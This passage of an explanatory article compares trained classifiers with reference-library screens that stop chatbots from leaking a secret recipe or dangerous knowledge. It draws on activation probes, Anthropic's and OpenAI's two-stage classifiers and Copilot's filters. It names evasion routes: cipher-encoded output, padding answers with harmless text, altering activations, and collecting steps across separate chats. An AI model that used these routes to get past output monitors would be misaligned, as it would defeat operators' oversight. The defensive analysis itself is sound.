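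A reference-based screen could use the same idea by averaging the few smallest distances in an answer instead of acting on the smallest. An ordinary pottery article with one near match would then be more likely to pass, but so would a long, otherwise harmless answer that stated the secret ingredient once. The probe from He and colleagues partly avoids this problem because its windows overlap, and eight of them can fit into 23 word pieces, about one sentence. Triples don't overlap in this way, so averaging works much better for detecting a procedure with many steps than a single fact.

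He and colleagues tested the probe on text encoded with five ciphers that replace or rearrange characters. Its AUROC was only about 0.60 when the model couldn't decode the cipher. After they fine-tuned the model to understand the ciphers, the same probe reached about 0.99 without retraining, almost as high as on plain text. The probe can use the decoding that the model has already done, whereas a filter that reads text has to decode it first. An attacker who trains the model to understand a cipher therefore also makes the probe work better on text in that cipher.

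This works only if the operator can read the model's activations. A pottery that rents a chatbot from another company usually can't, though one that runs an open model can. He and colleagues also used a fixed set of ciphers in their test, and they acknowledge that nobody was trying to fool the probe. An attacker could pad an answer with harmless text or try to make the model's activations less revealing. Long professional conversations full of technical terms still caused false alarms.

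### Filters in commercial products

Commercial products already use reference matching to block particular texts. GitHub's programming assistant Copilot has a setting that hides suggestions matching public code, and Microsoft's Azure cloud service offers a check for known material such as song lyrics. These checks are aimed mainly at copied wording, which is roughly what copyright protects, so a paraphrase that gets past them may not be a failure. The same checks would be too literal for the pottery, for the same reason that Ippolito and colleagues' exact-match filter let near-copies through.

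OpenAI added a trained monitor to o3 and o4-mini to guard against biological and chemical misuse. It detects prompts about dangerous materials and instructs the model to withhold harmful advice, according to CADE's *OpenAI deploys new safeguards for AI models to curb biothreat risks*. Cunningham and colleagues describe OpenAI's system as also having two stages. A fast classifier checks whether the content concerns biology, and a second classifier that uses more compute examines only the content that does. Anthropic's first stage looks for signs of a jailbreak rather than a topic, so it can ignore harmless biology content such as a student's homework.

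A reference screen that used embedding distance only to choose which answers to read more closely would resemble OpenAI's system more than Anthropic's, because it would choose them by subject. At a pottery, though, the first stage would send nearly every conversation to the second, because nearly every customer asks about glazes.

With GPT-5, OpenAI also shifted the model's own training from judging the user's intent towards judging the answer. OpenAI argues that choosing only between answering and refusing works badly in fields such as biology, where a general answer can be safe and a detailed one harmful. It reports that the change improved safety, especially on questions with both legitimate and harmful uses. A reference library must also distinguish general statements from detailed ones. If the pottery's customers already know that Merrow Blue contains shell and only the proportion is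 secret, the library needs an entry for "12% shell". The screen must still let "contains shell" through, although the two statements are likely to be very close in embedding space.

### Choosing between a classifier and a library

GuardrailAgent's comparison with Llama Guard 4 was the closest to a direct test of the two approaches, and the two systems' output checks performed almost equally well. The wider comparison in the table relies mostly on separate experiments or on reasoning from how each kind of filter works.

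| | Trained classifier | Reference-based screen | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| New wording | Caught most attacks of kinds absent from its training | Embeddings often place a reworded fact further away than an altered one | Each measured, but not on the same test |
| New facts | Can catch an unlisted fact in a known category | Misses it unless it lies close to an entry | Inferred |
| Updating | New rules, new examples and retraining | One new entry | Inferred |
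| Explaining a block | A score at a point in the answer | The sentence and the entry it matched | Inferred |
| Cost | Small, if a cheap check handles most traffic | Depends mainly on the extractor | Measured for classifiers, inferred for the screen |

The evidence on new wording is much stronger for trained classifiers than for reference libraries, because Anthropic tested the classifiers on techniques absent from their training data. A classifier can learn what many rewordings of a fact have in common instead of only storing them, as a library does.

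Whether a trained classifier can recognise new facts depends on why the knowledge is prohibited. Instructions for purifying a nerve agent are dangerous in themselves, so a classifier that has learned the category may recognise a method nobody has listed. But a secret recipe gives a classifier no such clue. "Merrow Blue gets its colour from mussel shell" and "Merrow Blue gets its colour from cobalt" look equally harmless, and only someone who knows the recipe can tell which one is a leak. A classifier would have to learn the secret during training, and its weights would then act as a reference library that is hard to edit. Private data poses the same problem, because one home address looks much like another.

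A classifier could also learn to block every statement about what Merrow Blue contains, true or false. The training data would not need to include the secret, and the classifier would avoid confirming a customer's lucky guess. But the pottery could no longer tell customers with allergies that the glaze contains no lead, or share other safe facts about its contents.

Written rules make retraining easier. Sharma and colleagues could change the constitution and generate new examples without collecting any by hand. But the operator still has to retrain the classifier, choose a new threshold and check that the change hasn't broken something else. After adding a library entry, the operator needs to check only for new false alarms.

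When an answer matches a library entry, a reviewer can examine that entry, and an unfair block is easy to trace and fix. A constitution explains what the developers intended, but a high classifier score doesn't identify the rule that an answer broke. A library match can also be misleading. If the screen matches the 4% shell in a well-known glaze to the pottery's 12%, the log will show a high-confidence match to the right entry for the wrong reason.

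The claim that the library needs less compute than a classifier is doubtful. Comparing numbers takes little compute, but the fullest version of the screen needs a language model to extract triples from every answer, and that model has to write text as well as read it. A classifier of the same size only has to read the exchange and produce a score, and Anthropic's production system avoids even that step for about 94.5% of traffic. A reference-based screen could save compute in the same way, by embedding whole sentences first and extracting triples only from the few that come near a library entry. However, the screen would then miss any leak that the sentence embeddings missed.

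The exchange classifier processes only the current conversation, so it may detect a customer collecting the six finishing steps one after another, but it can't track that customer across chats. A running count of matched triples could, but it requires a library to match them against.
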